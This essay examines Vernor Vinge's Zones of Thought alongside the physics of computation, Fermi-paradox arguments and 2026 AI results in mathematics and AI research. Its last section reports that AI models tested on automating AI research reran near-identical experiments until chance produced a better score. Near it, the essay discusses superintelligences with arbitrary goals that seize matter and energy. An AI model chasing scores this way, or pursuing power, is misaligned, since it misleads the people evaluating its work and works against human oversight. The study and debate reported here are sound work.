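# Vernor Vinge's Zones of Thought and the limits of intelligence

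## The four Zones and why Vinge invented them

The Zones of Thought are four regions of the Milky Way in *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), a science-fiction novel by the American writer Vernor Vinge. The laws of physics differ between Zones, and each Zone has its own ceiling on intelligence and technology. Almost nothing can think close to the galactic centre. The Powers live at the outer edge. "Powers" is the novel's word for superintelligences, which are minds that greatly exceed the best human minds in nearly every field. The story starts when human researchers wake a hostile Power, the Blight, from an ancient archive. In debates about advanced artificial intelligence (AI), people use the Zones as an image of physical limits on intelligence and the Blight as a parable of catastrophe.

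Vinge (1944–2024) was a mathematician and computer scientist at San Diego State University. He retired in 2000 to write full-time, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor*. He had published stories since 1965 and made his reputation with *True Names* (1981), a novella about hackers in a virtual world. *A Fire Upon the Deep* shared the 1993 Hugo Award, one of science fiction's main prizes, with Connie Willis's *Doomsday Book*.

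### From the centre outward

The Unthinking Depths surround the galactic centre and allow only minimal intelligence, living or artificial. A ship that strays into them cannot get out, because neither its crew nor its computers can still run it. The character Pham Nuwen reached the edge of the Depths with a fleet of twenty ships, which flew inward on the theory that the oldest civilizations must live near the core, where the stars are closer together. The voyage lasted a thousand years and covered 250 light-years. Then the ships lost contact with one another, sometimes without warning and sometimes after computer failures or gross incompetence. The survivors blamed a faulty component. By the end, Pham recalls, they were "staggering around at about IQ 60", and he suspects that he killed the crew himself by fooling with the life support.

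Earth lies in the next region out, the Slow Zone. Human minds work normally there, but nothing travels faster than light and nobody has true AI. *A Finite Future* (2011), a Tor.com essay on one of Vinge's later novels, adds "real nanotech" to this list of impossibilities. Pham's people, a trading fleet named the Qeng Ho, come about as close to greatness as a Slow Zone civilization can. They have several hundred ramscoops (ships that gather their fuel from the gas between the stars), which reach almost a third of the speed of light. They have settled thirty worlds in nearly three thousand years, and their crews spend decades in frozen sleep between ports.

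The ban on AI in the Slow Zone is softer in Vinge's working notes than in most summaries of the book. When an electronic edition made the notes public, Vinge explained in *Behind the Scenes of A Fire Upon the Deep* that about a quarter of the manuscript was hidden commentary. In one note he reasons that machines of human-level intelligence ought to be possible in the Slow Zone, but that the local civilizations could not build one from scratch because the computing would take longer than such civilizations normally last. Vinge warned readers that the notes were tentative, and he marked this one as a problem, unsure how serious it was. Still, it suggests that he was thinking of a limit on what the inhabitants can develop as much as on what can run.

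The Beyond lies outside the Slow Zone. AI, faster-than-light travel and faster-than-light communication work there, and they work better farther out. Ships cross space in a long series of jumps, and each jump takes longer as a ship descends towards the Slow Zone. At the bottom of the Beyond, a ship travels one light-year a day. A voyage of about 21,000 light-years from the Middle Beyond is planned to take thirty days, an average of about 700 light-years a day. Other technology also works better farther out. Links between minds and computers run poorly in the Middle Beyond, and the antigravity fabric that holds up a spaceport there needs constant, ruinously expensive replacement from the High Beyond.

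Living brains don't become more intelligent in the Beyond. Ravna Bergsndot, a human librarian and one of the main characters, reflects that natives of the Beyond and "primitives" from the Slow Zone have the same possible intelligence. Building a truly superhuman mind requires going farther out, although summaries differ on this, and according to SF Encyclopedia superhuman AI is possible in the Beyond. The closest example in Ravna's part of the story is a group of High Beyond traders, wired to their machines, who "teetered on the edge of transsapience".

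Moving down through the Zones also affects machines sooner than people. As Ravna's ship descends, its automation loses abilities one by one, until it can no longer produce the artificial surf that comforts an alien crew member. Human intelligence is unaffected in the Beyond and most of the Slow Zone, and fails only near the Unthinking Depths. A ship that slips from the Beyond into the Slow Zone therefore still has a competent crew but loses its faster-than-light drive. Ships that work near the border carry a ramscoop engine and sleeping berths for this reason, as Fantasy Literature's *A Fire Upon the Deep by Vernor Vinge* notes. At a third of light speed, even one light-year takes three years, and the crew may come home far out of date.

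The Transcend is the outermost Zone and the home of the Powers. In the novel, a species of roughly human ability reaches the limits of its Zone within a few thousand years of starting to develop technology. In the Transcend, superhuman minds can appear so fast that they destroy their makers, and software that is inert in the lower Zones can become sentient. Powers seldom stay in touch with lesser beings for more than five or ten years. Ravna's employers call one of them Old One because they have known it for eleven years.

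These borders shift slightly all the time, and tracking the shifts is a main purpose of the ships built for the bottom of the Beyond. During Ravna's voyage, the border region suffers its worst disturbance in a thousand years, which, together with damage to the ship, raises the estimated travel time from thirty days to about 120. The characters have many theories about why the Zones exist, but nobody in the novel knows, and Vinge leaves open whether they are natural or the work of some superhuman builder.

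### The plot

The Straumli Realm, a human civilization in the High Beyond, sends researchers to an abandoned archive just inside the Transcend, where they wake the Blight. One ship escapes with a family and a hold full of sleeping children. It lands near the bottom of the Beyond, on a world of doglike creatures called Tines, who are intelligent only in packs and have medieval technology. The Tines kill the parents, and the son and daughter end up on opposing sides of a local war. The ship also carries the Countermeasure, a device that can stop the Blight. Ravna sets out to fetch it with two plantlike traders and Pham, whom her employers have revived from the wreck of his ship. The Blight takes over whole civilizations and sends a fleet after the group. On the Tines' world, Pham sets off the Countermeasure, which pushes the Slow Zone outward by thousands of light-years. The surge stops the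 Blight but also drops thousands of civilizations into a region where their technology cannot work. Trillions of people die, and the survivors on the Tines' world are stranded.

### The problem the Zones solved

Vinge believed that superhuman intelligence was only decades away, which made it hard for him to write the books he liked. In March 1993, a year after the novel came out, he set out this belief in *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), an essay for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. The essay named four ways in which technology might produce minds smarter than ours: computers that "wake up", large networks that do the same, very close links between people and machines, and biological improvement of the brain. Such minds would speed up all progress, including the creation of still smarter minds. Past some point, which he called the Singularity, humans could no longer predict what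 came next. "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030", he wrote. He thought that nobody could prevent it or safely confine the minds it produced. In *A Chat with Vernor Vinge* (Ottinger, 2011), he said he still expected it by 2030 unless something like a nuclear war intervened.

The essay came out after the novel, but the idea behind it is older than both. Vinge told Jayme Lynn Blaschke, in *Vernor Vinge* (2003), that he first used "singularity" in this sense on a conference panel in 1982. He had run into the literary problem even earlier. His first sale to an American magazine, "Bookworm, Run!" (1966), was about a chimpanzee whose intelligence had been amplified by researchers. When he then tried a story about something like an amplified human, John W. Campbell, the editor of *Analog*, rejected it with a letter that began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither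 can anyone else."

Campbell's objection later became a rule, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky states as Vinge's Law: a character cannot be significantly smarter than its author. To know what a much smarter person would do, the author would have to be that smart. Similarly, anyone who could predict every move of a champion chess program could play those moves and be just as strong. Authors can partly get around this by spending months on a puzzle that the character solves in seconds, or by setting up the means of escape three chapters ahead. But this only makes the character quicker, and Vinge did not think speed was the important part. In his essay he asked whether a dog's mind, run very fast for a thousand years of dog life, would ever arrive at a human insight.

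Vinge learned from Campbell's letter to keep superhuman characters offstage, or to show them as children or in disguise. SF Encyclopedia describes a related method, which is to start with an animal or a dull-witted person so that readers can still follow the heightened mind. These methods can work in a story with one superhuman, but they help much less in a story set thousands of years from now, because if the Singularity is due by 2030, everyone in the far future lives after it. Vinge wrote in the essay that writers of hard science fiction, which tries to respect real science, had come to feel "an opaque wall across the future". Galactic empires had once seemed to belong to posthumans, and now even empires within one solar system did. He told Blaschke this was sad because neither he nor his audience was posthuman.

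Vinge told Blaschke about two ways round the wall. One is a huge disaster that knocks civilization back to a level an author can describe. The other is "the gimmick I used in my space operas", the Zones, which "provide a very tunable restriction on progress". Technology starts advancing again after a disaster, but a Zone holds a civilization under its ceiling for as long as the border stays where it is. The restriction is tunable because Vinge could choose the ceiling for each scene by choosing the place. He put starships and talking networks in the Beyond, and gunpowder and castles on the Tines' world at its lower edge. The minds that he could not write are in the Transcend, where the reader hardly sees them. Old One speaks to Ravna only through Pham. Vinge wrote that he found this arrangement after scrapping an early version of Ravna's storyline, and that it gave him a direct witness to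 the Slow Zone, the Depths and the Powers.

The Zones kept the Powers at a distance, but not every reader found the Powers believable. In *Re: Zones of Thought*, an email to a discussion list, Yudkowsky (1996) wrote that Vinge could portray a Power no better than an amoeba could portray a human. He argued that a real Power would not fade out after ten years, would not let the Blight surprise it, and would rewrite the Zones whenever it liked. He did not consider the Zones the least realistic part of the book.

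Vinge also did not defend the Zones as a guess about the universe. In *Vernor Vinge Norwescon 33 Interview*, Raymond McCauley (2009) described them as a creative answer to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no alien civilizations, and asked what Vinge really thought. Vinge replied, "Of course, the Zones notion is just a fiction to make these stories possible", and said he had no idea what the true answer was. He also said that the Singularity was on track. He thus invented a physical ceiling on intelligence because he did not expect to find one, and anyone who cites the Zones as evidence for such a ceiling does so without his support.

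### Before and after the novel

Vinge had worked out most of the setting by the Christmas break of 1987–88, when he wrote "The Blabber", the first story to use it. In the novella, published in 1988, traders from the Beyond visit a human colony just inside the Slow Zone and offer advanced technology in exchange for cultural artefacts (Brown, 2017, *A Book To Make You Fall in Love with Science Fiction*). The story is set after the novel, although Vinge wrote it before he knew the novel's details.

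Two more novels followed. *A Deepness in the Sky* (1999) takes place tens of thousands of years earlier and entirely within the Slow Zone. Its characters don't know that the Zones exist. To them, as *A Finite Future* observes, the Slow Zone is the universe, and the younger Pham dreams of finding something greater towards the galactic core, which is the wrong direction. *The Children of the Sky* (2011) returns to the Tines' world and takes place two to ten years after *A Fire Upon the Deep*.

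The idea that intelligence might depend on location was not wholly new. In his introduction to a 2020 edition of Vinge's novel, the critic John Clute traces it to tales like Poul Anderson's *Brain Wave* (1954), though the Fantasy Literature reviewer had never met the premise before. In Anderson's novel, the Earth drifts out of a region of space that has dulled brains for millions of years. EBSCO's *Brain Wave by Poul Anderson* describes how society strains under the sudden rise in intelligence. Vinge may have had such books in mind, because he reminded himself in a working note to have someone mention that something like the Zones "did show up in fiction".

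Anderson is only a partial precedent for the Zones. He uses the dulling region once, to cause a single event, and then follows people who get cleverer. Vinge makes it permanent geography and uses it mostly to stop anyone from getting too clever. Anderson also supplies a rough mechanism. His region hampers electromagnetic and electrochemical processes, which would at least affect nerve cells. Vinge worried about his own mechanism, and in a note beside the chapter in which Pham describes the Depths, he asked whether he had made it plausible that the same Zones should govern both faster-than-light travel and intelligence. One of his advance readers answered "Not really, so far".

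## How the Zones compare with the real physics of computation

Vinge's reader had a point, since nothing in known physics would disable a starship and dull a mind at the same border. Physics does limit computers, though, and "a physical limit on intelligence" can mean three different things. The laws of nature might differ from place to place, as they do in the novel. The laws might be the same everywhere while conditions differ, in the way that water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain. Or a single limit might apply everywhere. Physicists have found limits that apply everywhere and conditions that make computing more efficient in some places than in others, but they have not found laws that vary from place to place.

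### Ceilings that apply everywhere

The best-known limit is the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information, called the Landauer limit after Rolf Landauer. At the microscopic level, two different states never merge into one. When a computer resets a bit that might have been 0 or 1, the difference between those states must therefore be preserved elsewhere, usually in the random motion of nearby molecules, which is heat. The minimum energy is kT ln 2, where T is the temperature in kelvins, k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and ln 2 is about 0.69. Takahashi's *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) puts this minimum at 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature and the switching energy of a modern computer at about 10⁻¹⁷ joules, thousands of times higher.

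The Landauer limit applies only to steps that destroy information. In 1973 Charles Bennett, also of IBM, showed that a computer can avoid such steps by storing every intermediate result, copying out the answer, and then running the calculation backwards to its starting state. In principle this takes almost no energy, but real computers make errors, and correcting them means erasing bits. A computer also reaches the limit only if it stays in equilibrium the whole time, so any calculation that finishes in a finite time must use more energy, as *Energy-Time-Accuracy Tradeoffs in Thermodynamic Computing* (2026) points out.

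Physics also limits how fast a computer can run. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), the physicist Seth Lloyd started from a theorem of quantum mechanics that a system with average energy E needs at least πħ/2E seconds to change into a clearly distinguishable state, where ħ is Planck's reduced constant, about 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. Flipping a bit is such a change, so a computer with energy E can perform at most 2E/πħ operations per second. Dividing the energy among more processors doesn't help because each one then runs more slowly. Lloyd imagined a one-kilogram laptop that used all its mass as energy for computing (E = mc²), and calculated a limit of 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. In *Natural Intelligence*, Lloyd and Reilly (2025) estimate that all the world's digital processors together perform between 10²⁰ and 10²² operations per second.

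Nobody is going to build this laptop, because its memory would be a plasma at nearly 600 million kelvins and clearing its errors would take about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, roughly the output of the Sun. Lloyd stressed that engineers may never reach the limit. He also estimated that a kilogram of ordinary matter, storing about one bit on each atomic nucleus, could perform 10⁴⁰ operations per second.

Lloyd's bound also assumes that every logical step requires a change to a distinguishable state. Jordan (2017), in *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, described quantum systems that can run through any number of steps while passing through only about three distinguishable states. He concluded that energy alone does not cap the speed of computing, and that a real cap also depends on limits to how densely information can be packed and how fast it can travel. If anything, this leaves more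 room for improvement over present computers than Lloyd thought.

Information can't travel faster than light. A signal takes about 42 milliseconds to cross a computer as wide as the Earth, while a processor running at three billion cycles per second completes more than 120 million cycles. The parts of a very large computer must therefore work mostly on their own. Even in Lloyd's laptop, which is ten centimetres across, a message takes about ten billion times as long to cross the machine as a bit takes to flip. The links also have limited capacity. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) applies Claude Shannon's 1948 formula for communication channels to AI, and notes that a system cannot produce tokens (the fragments of words that language models read and write) faster than its wiring and memory links can carry them.

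### From computing to intelligence

None of these physical limits sets a maximum on intelligence. The Landauer limit is the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, Lloyd's bound is a maximum number of steps per second, and light-speed delay is the time a signal takes to arrive. A machine's intelligence also depends on how it uses its bits and steps, which is why a good chess program beats a bad one on the same computer.

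The human brain also operates far below the physical limits. It runs on about 20 watts, which at the Landauer limit and room temperature would be enough to erase 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. Lloyd and Reilly estimate that the brain performs between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁸ operations per second, counting the firing of nerve cells and synapses, or about 10¹⁹, counting every molecule that carries a signal across a synapse. Lloyd's bound for an object of the brain's mass is more than 10³¹ times the highest of these estimates. Takahashi concludes that physical law does not rule out a mass-market device that computes as much as a brain, but adds that going far beyond human performance on conventional digital computers would take a great deal of energy.

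The inefficiency of today's computers is an engineering problem, and perhaps a temporary one. *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (2025) attributes it to the design of digital hardware and argues that today's machines are not close to any physical limit.

Even with this much room for computing power to grow, ability might grow far less. Takahashi points out that for many problems the work grows exponentially with the size of the problem, so more computing power brings only a logarithmic gain. If looking one move further ahead in a game takes ten times as much work, a computer a billion times faster sees only nine moves further. This is a serious reason not to read Lloyd's 10⁵⁰ as a measure of how superhuman a mind could be. But it applies to particular problems and methods, and a better method can remove or avoid the exponential growth, though the physics doesn't determine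 how often that happens.

Light-speed delay also limits reactions more than it limits understanding. Takahashi notes that a person takes about 100 milliseconds to respond because of the size of the brain and the speed of its nerves. An Earth-sized mind could send a signal across itself and back in 85 milliseconds, so even if it had to consult all its parts, it might react about as fast as a person. It could react far more slowly than a smaller mind and still give better answers.

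In *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, Takahashi and Hayashi (2026) try to connect physics with intelligence more directly. They propose measuring how many bits a system learns about the structure of its environment per joule. For a machine that reuses its memory, the Landauer limit caps this figure at about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits per joule at room temperature, far more than current hardware achieves. But the measure depends on which environment and which energy costs are counted, and they do not offer it as a universal score for intelligence. A system could learn a lot about its surroundings and still fail to achieve its goals. They also observe that the best-known formal definition of machine intelligence, by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, leaves out physical resources.

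### Could the laws differ by place?

Zones would require the laws of physics to vary from place to place, because a limit on computation that is the same everywhere cannot produce them. Lloyd's bound contains constants of nature, and *Is the Universe roughly-tuned for computing?* (2015) considers what would happen if those constants had other values. Computers would have more capacity if light were faster, and less if gravity were stronger. One could therefore picture the Zones as regions with different constants.

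Slowing light enough to limit human thought would destroy the brain first, however. For Lloyd's bound to fall to the level of a working human brain, the speed of light would have to drop to roughly 30 billionths of a metre per second. Electrons in ordinary atoms move at millions of metres per second, so atoms as we know them would cease to exist long before light became that slow. The minds of Pham's crew failed while their bodies went on breathing, which means that the Zones somehow affect thought specifically. There is also no sign that physical laws vary by region. Light from stars all over the Milky Way carries the spectral lines of the same elements, so atoms evidently behave alike throughout it.

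### The cold outskirts

Conditions do vary across the galaxy, and temperature matters most here because the Landauer limit is proportional to it. A large object in interstellar space settles at the temperature at which it radiates as much energy as it absorbs from starlight. Stars are closer together towards the galactic centre, so objects farther out are colder and can process more information with the same energy. In *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI* (2005), Ćirković and Bradbury suggest that advanced civilizations would therefore move their computers outward. They proposed this partly to explain why nobody has found any aliens.

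Their formula for the largest number of bits that a given amount of energy can process is 1.05 × 10¹⁶ × E/T, with E in ergs (ten-millionths of a joule) and T in kelvins. It is a rearrangement of the Landauer limit, which gives the minimum energy per bit. One erg can process at most 3.5 × 10¹⁴ bits at 30 kelvins and 1.05 × 10¹⁵ at 10 kelvins. The coldest natural surroundings in intergalactic space are at about 2.7 kelvins, the temperature of the radiation left over from the Big Bang, where the maximum is 3.8 × 10¹⁵ bits. Moving a computer there from a 30-kelvin site would therefore raise its maximum efficiency about elevenfold.

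Efficiency also rises slowly with distance. Far from the centre, the whole galaxy is effectively a point source, so its light weakens with the square of the distance. The power an object radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature, so its temperature falls only with the square root of the distance. Efficiency rises at the same rate, so doubling the distance makes a computer 1.4 times as efficient.

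The density of matter falls much faster. Ćirković and Bradbury assume that it drops by a factor of about 2.7 every 10,000 light-years in the galactic disc. A civilization that moved from 65,000 to 130,000 light-years from the centre to gain that factor of 1.4 would find the disc almost 800 times sparser. They accept that the supply of matter sets the outer edge of what they call the Galactic technological zone. They add that the shortage of heavy elements there is less of a problem than it seems, because a civilization could make its own from hydrogen and waste less energy than stars do.

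Ćirković and Bradbury name *A Fire Upon the Deep* as a forerunner of their theory that put advanced civilizations at the galaxy's edge "without the thermodynamical rationale", and they rightly call the likeness rough. Both favor the edge, but their theory has no threshold at which thought stops. A human brain works at about 310 kelvins, where the minimum energy needed to erase a bit is over a hundred times what it is in deep space. The crew of a starship with a heated cabin would think as well near the galaxy's center as at its edge. Temperatures don't form neat rings either, because some of the coldest places, at around 10 kelvins, are gas clouds well inside the disc, though these are poor sites for computers because they give birth to massive stars and break up within about a million years. The nearest real counterpart to the Unthinking Depths may be the danger from exploding stars, which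 is greater in the inner galaxy, but an explosion would destroy a computer rather than make it less intelligent. Ćirković and Bradbury also explicitly assume that the laws of physics are the same everywhere, so their theory doesn't support the novel's version.

The case for going somewhere cold is weaker for a civilization that depends on starlight. It might surround a star with machinery, called a Dyson sphere, and use the energy for computing. The sphere has to radiate away all the energy it absorbs. Halving its temperature doubles the number of bits it can erase, but requires sixteen times the surface area. Wright (2023), in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*, finds that the best use of a limited amount of material is generally a very small, hot sphere. He also finds little advantage in nesting shells so that each runs on the waste heat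 of the one inside it, a design that Bradbury had made popular.

Astrobiologists have begun to map such trade-offs more generally. The habitable zone of a star is the range of orbits in which a planet could have liquid water. Scharf and Witkowski (2023), in *Rebuilding the Habitable Zone From the Bottom Up with Computational Zones*, extend the idea to any environment where matter can process information, whether in cells or in machines. The amount of computing in a place depends on the energy available, the number of states its matter can take, and the material that does the computing. The name recalls Vinge's Zones, but these zones blend gradually into one another and could extend almost indefinitely. A place can also have plenty of energy but little material, so places farther out are not necessarily better for computing.

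### Black holes and the way in

The philosopher Clément Vidal argues in *Black Holes* (2011) that advanced civilizations would head in the opposite direction, towards black holes, partly because gas falling towards a spinning black hole can release up to fifty times as much energy as the fusion that powers stars. Black holes also bend light, so they could serve as telescopes. Vidal proposes that some X-ray binaries, in which a black hole or other dense object pulls gas from a companion star, are civilizations feeding on stars. Low-mass systems of this kind are unusually common within about three light-years of the galactic centre, and he asks whether they are migrating towards the giant black hole there. Pham's fleet flew inward on a similar hunch, and the voyage ended badly.

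Vidal calls the exercise highly speculative and admits that X-ray binaries may all be natural. His argument from computing is also weaker than he suggests. He cites Lloyd for the view that the ultimate computer is a black hole, but by Lloyd's figures, squeezing the one-kilogram laptop into a black hole leaves its speed unchanged and cuts its memory from about 10³¹ bits to about 10¹⁶. Its parts are in closer contact, but that helps only with calculations that must proceed one step at a time. Lloyd also doubted that anyone could build such a computer.

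A better thermodynamic argument for the centre comes from a footnote in *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017), which notes that very large black holes are now far colder than the background radiation. The black hole at the centre of the Milky Way has about four million times the mass of the Sun, so by the paper's formula its temperature is near 10⁻¹⁴ kelvins. In principle, then, the best place in the galaxy to dump waste heat is in the middle of the Unthinking Depths, though it would be difficult to get the heat into the hole through the hot gas and starlight around it.

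### Waiting for a colder universe

Sandberg and colleagues were mainly interested in when a civilization should compute. The universe cools as it expands, so a civilization could stay where it is and wait for its surroundings to get colder. They call this aestivation, the word for sleeping through a hot summer. In about 1.4 trillion years the background will reach its lowest temperature, roughly 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvins, and each joule will then be enough for 10³⁰ times as many erasures as it is today. The mass of the Earth, converted to energy then, would power more computing than the mass of the whole observable universe converted now.

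A civilization would have to compute extremely slowly to get the full gain. At the lowest temperature, one the size of a cluster of galaxies would need 100 quadrillion years to radiate away the heat from a single erasure, and a message would take 326 million years to cross it. Sandberg and colleagues consider 10⁻⁸ kelvins a more realistic target, because below that quantum effects cause more errors than heat does. The universe will cool to that temperature in about 270 billion years. The gain will then be a factor of a few hundred million, still far more than the elevenfold gain from leaving the galaxy.

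Bennett, whose reversible computer makes most of these schemes possible, thinks the argument for waiting is wrong. In *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019) object that it treats the background radiation as the only place to put unwanted disorder, when the present universe is full of others. If two bodies are at different temperatures, heat flowing from the hot one to the cold one can drive an engine, and the engine can erase bits by pushing their disorder into the cold body until the temperatures are equal. The number of bits depends only on how far the two bodies were from equilibrium at the start, not on the temperature of the sky, so a civilization that erases its bits today gives up nothing later.

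They conclude that waiting would be worthwhile only after a civilization had taken control of all the matter it could reach and used up every such difference. Their model is simple, and they concede that a more realistic treatment of the background radiation might overturn both sides' conclusions. But Sandberg confirmed that they had summarized his argument fairly, and they dispute its central assumption.

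The same objection weakens the case for moving to the outskirts. If a civilization can push its disorder into nearby matter, it gains much less from a cold sky and most needs matter that is still out of equilibrium. Bennett and colleagues expect such a civilization to seize as much of the universe as it can. Most of the Milky Way's stars and gas lie inward, toward the Unthinking Depths.

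## Arguments that something holds superintelligence back

A civilization that seized as much of the universe as it could ought to be easy to spot, but astronomers have found no sign of one. This is called the Fermi paradox, after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked over lunch at Los Alamos in the 1950s where everybody was. Live Science's *Superintelligent AI in space could explain the Fermi Paradox* credits Michael Hart with setting out the argument formally in 1975. According to Scientific American, a simple estimate shows that an advanced civilization could have reached every corner of the galaxy in much less time than the galaxy has existed. Even Pham's traders, at a third of light speed, could cross a disc 100,000 light-years wide in about 300,000 years, and the galaxy is more than ten billion years old.

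Vinge told Blaschke that the Fermi paradox and the Singularity were "almost to me the dual of each other". If technological species usually build superintelligences, the lack of any sign of alien civilizations is harder to explain, because machines can spread without air, food or habitable planets. If something stops every species from building superintelligences, it may stop us too.

Silence alone is weak evidence for a limit on intelligence, however. Centauri Dreams' *Does Artificial Intelligence Explain the Fermi Question?* (2024) credits the economist Robin Hanson with the term "great filter", which means whatever keeps most lifeless planets from ever producing a visible civilization. The filter may lie in our past, for example if life almost never starts, in which case the silence would not be evidence about AI.

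The astronomer Michael Garrett suggests in The Conversation's *AI may be to blame for our failure to make contact* that AI is the filter, and that most species do not survive it long enough to travel between stars. But an AI that destroyed its makers could still spread through the galaxy, so Garrett's idea explains the absence of aliens better than the absence of their machines. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (Cowing, 2026) presents the view of Ivliev, a mathematical economist, that AI makes the paradox sharper because expansion no longer needs crewed ships once factories can run and copy themselves in space. Ivliev concludes that old, stable civilizations with such industry probably never arose within reach of us.

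### Yudkowsky's list

Yudkowsky's *List of Zone Barriers* (1998) collects and rates fourteen possible reasons why superintelligences would leave ordinary minds alone or have little to do with them. He called these reasons Zone barriers, after Vinge, and hoped science-fiction authors would find the list useful.

| Rating in 1998 | Barriers |
|---|---|
| Moderate probability | Superintelligences leave the universe ("leakage"); they decide that no goal has any value and stop acting |
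| Low probability | They honour a pact to reserve some computing power for their makers; they keep earlier versions of upgraded people running |
| Slightly plausible | Our world is a simulation; they prefer certain regions of space; bottlenecks |
| Very slightly plausible | Humans have immortal souls; rival Powers cancel one another out; superintelligences have arbitrary goals |
| Not plausible | Our world is already the best possible; the Zones of Thought; a basic upper limit on intelligence; they choose not to interfere |

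Yudkowsky called the Zones an "ad-hoc method of putting mortals and Powers in the same story" and could not see how they would occur outside fiction. For fun, he suggested a mechanism in which beings at the galactic centre use up a substance that all thought requires, so nobody else there can think, but the supply recovers farther out. He rated a version by the novelist David Brin higher. In it, advanced minds can go anywhere but prefer to live near neutron stars and black holes. The galactic temperature gradient would be a similar voluntary barrier.

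He gave leakage his highest rating. In this scenario, if superintelligences find our universe inhospitable and easy to escape, they leave at once, and our world stays untouched except perhaps for a few artefacts. This would explain an empty sky only if all of them leave, and known physics includes no way to leave the universe.

A bottleneck is a stage on the way to superintelligence where progress gets stuck. Yudkowsky thought bottlenecks could appear almost anywhere but that few would be near the human level, and he expected nanotechnology and quantum computing to carry minds quickly past that level. If he was wrong, the result would be beings with gigantic, very fast minds but "basically human smartness".

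A basic upper limit on intelligence would permanently rule out minds much smarter than ours. Vinge granted that this sounded plausible, since nobody had seen a superhuman mind. His case against it was thin, mostly impatience with novels that use the idea. He also objected, rightly, that such a limit doesn't explain the Fermi paradox, because minds no better than ours could still fill the galaxy with slow ships.

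In the last entry on his list, Yudkowsky considered whether superintelligences might end up with "essentially arbitrary goals", perhaps ones that humans had programmed, and called this "totally improbable and incredibly dangerous". At the time he expected a superintelligence to discover the correct moral values, if there were any, a view he has since abandoned. In Read the Sequences' *My Naturalistic Awakening*, he says that in 2001 he was fighting "a rearguard action against the truth", giving more and more weight to a different scenario without admitting that he had been wrong. In another essay on Read the Sequences, he says that his mistake in 1997 was relying on a best guess, and that nobody should build a superintelligence on an interim understanding.

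His later work centred on the danger of AI with arbitrary goals, and this undermines one of the explanations he had rated highest, that a superintelligence might fall idle once it judged all goals worthless. A mind with arbitrary goals has no reason to drop them, and most goals are easier to reach with more matter and energy. The silence is therefore more puzzling on his later view than it was in 1998.

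### Software that gets too complicated

In *A Deepness in the Sky*, Slow Zone civilizations never build AI because their software becomes too complicated to manage. Hanson reviewed the novel in 1999 for the Extropians, a mailing list for enthusiasts of future technology, and found this limit plausible. He was less convinced that the characters would make little progress in physics over thousands of years, never achieve real nanotechnology, and leave most of the material around each star unused. He complained that readers of science fiction can't tell whether an author has good reasons for a limit or just needs it for the story, and wrote, "I suspect one big problem is that Vinge doesn't really believe in these limits." Ten years later, Vinge said he didn't really believe in the Zones.

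Another list member replied that Vinge had elsewhere described the Zones as limits on computation. Perhaps computers in the Beyond can efficiently solve NP-complete problems. Solutions to these problems, such as fitting hundreds of classes into a timetable, are easy to check but, as far as anyone knows, can take exponentially long to find. Such computers could do the calculations for faster-than-light travel and help create AI.

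This explains better than Vinge's notes do why one border should stop both starships and AI. But it doesn't explain the Unthinking Depths, because human brains think without any fast method for NP-complete problems. Whether ordinary computers could have such a method is the P versus NP question. It was still open in late November 2026, when the computer scientist Scott Aaronson called it the "Final Boss" of mathematics in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). If the answer is no, as most experts believe, ordinary computers can't have such a method anywhere in the galaxy.

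### A ceiling at the human level

If Earth were under a ceiling like the Slow Zone's, machines would stall short of the best human work. In January 2026 this was still plausible for mathematics. The mathematician Daniel Litt put that month's models at about the level of a contest problem, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math*. In May an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. Quanta Magazine called the result the first historically significant proof by an AI model. Human mathematicians substantially improved on the result within weeks.

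By autumn they were struggling to keep up. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) describes the 372 results OpenAI released on 6 October. They included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards for most of her career. She called its central construction "alien craziness". Another result broke a barrier on how fast large integers can be multiplied, which had stood since the 1960s. A third settled a question Aaronson had helped to pose in 2007, and the answer was the opposite of what most experts expected.

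On 20 November Levent Alpöge announced that Anthropic models had proved the generalized Riemann hypothesis, in 17.4 million lines of a language that lets a computer check every step. Bernhard Riemann had given up on proving the original hypothesis in 1859. On 23 November Anthropic and OpenAI each proved Valiant's conjecture, an algebraic analogue of P versus NP that researchers had treated since the late 1970s as a warm-up for that problem, as Aaronson (2026) explains in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

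These proofs rule out any ceiling below skilled human work in mathematics. Mathematics suits machines because a computer can check the answers, and progress may be slower in fields where nobody can check them. But the Slow Zone blocks true AI of every kind, and a limit that general would have shown up in mathematics too.

### Bottlenecks on the way up

The argument from bottlenecks is harder to dismiss. The quickest route to superintelligence would be for AI to take over AI research, with each generation building a better one, but progress may stall at that step. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to find a new training technique, giving each model 3,000 hours of GPU time. They compared the results with a technique from a recent human paper that neither model had seen. After a correction for slower training, Sol achieved 15% of the human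 technique's gain, apparently by reusing older ideas. Fable 5 found nothing useful. Both models reran near-identical experiments until chance produced a better score.

Newer models still fell short even though they had probably been trained on the paper, so Owen and Bye conclude that both coming up with ideas and carrying them out are bottlenecks. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a similar test based on two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' authors rejected the agents' answers.

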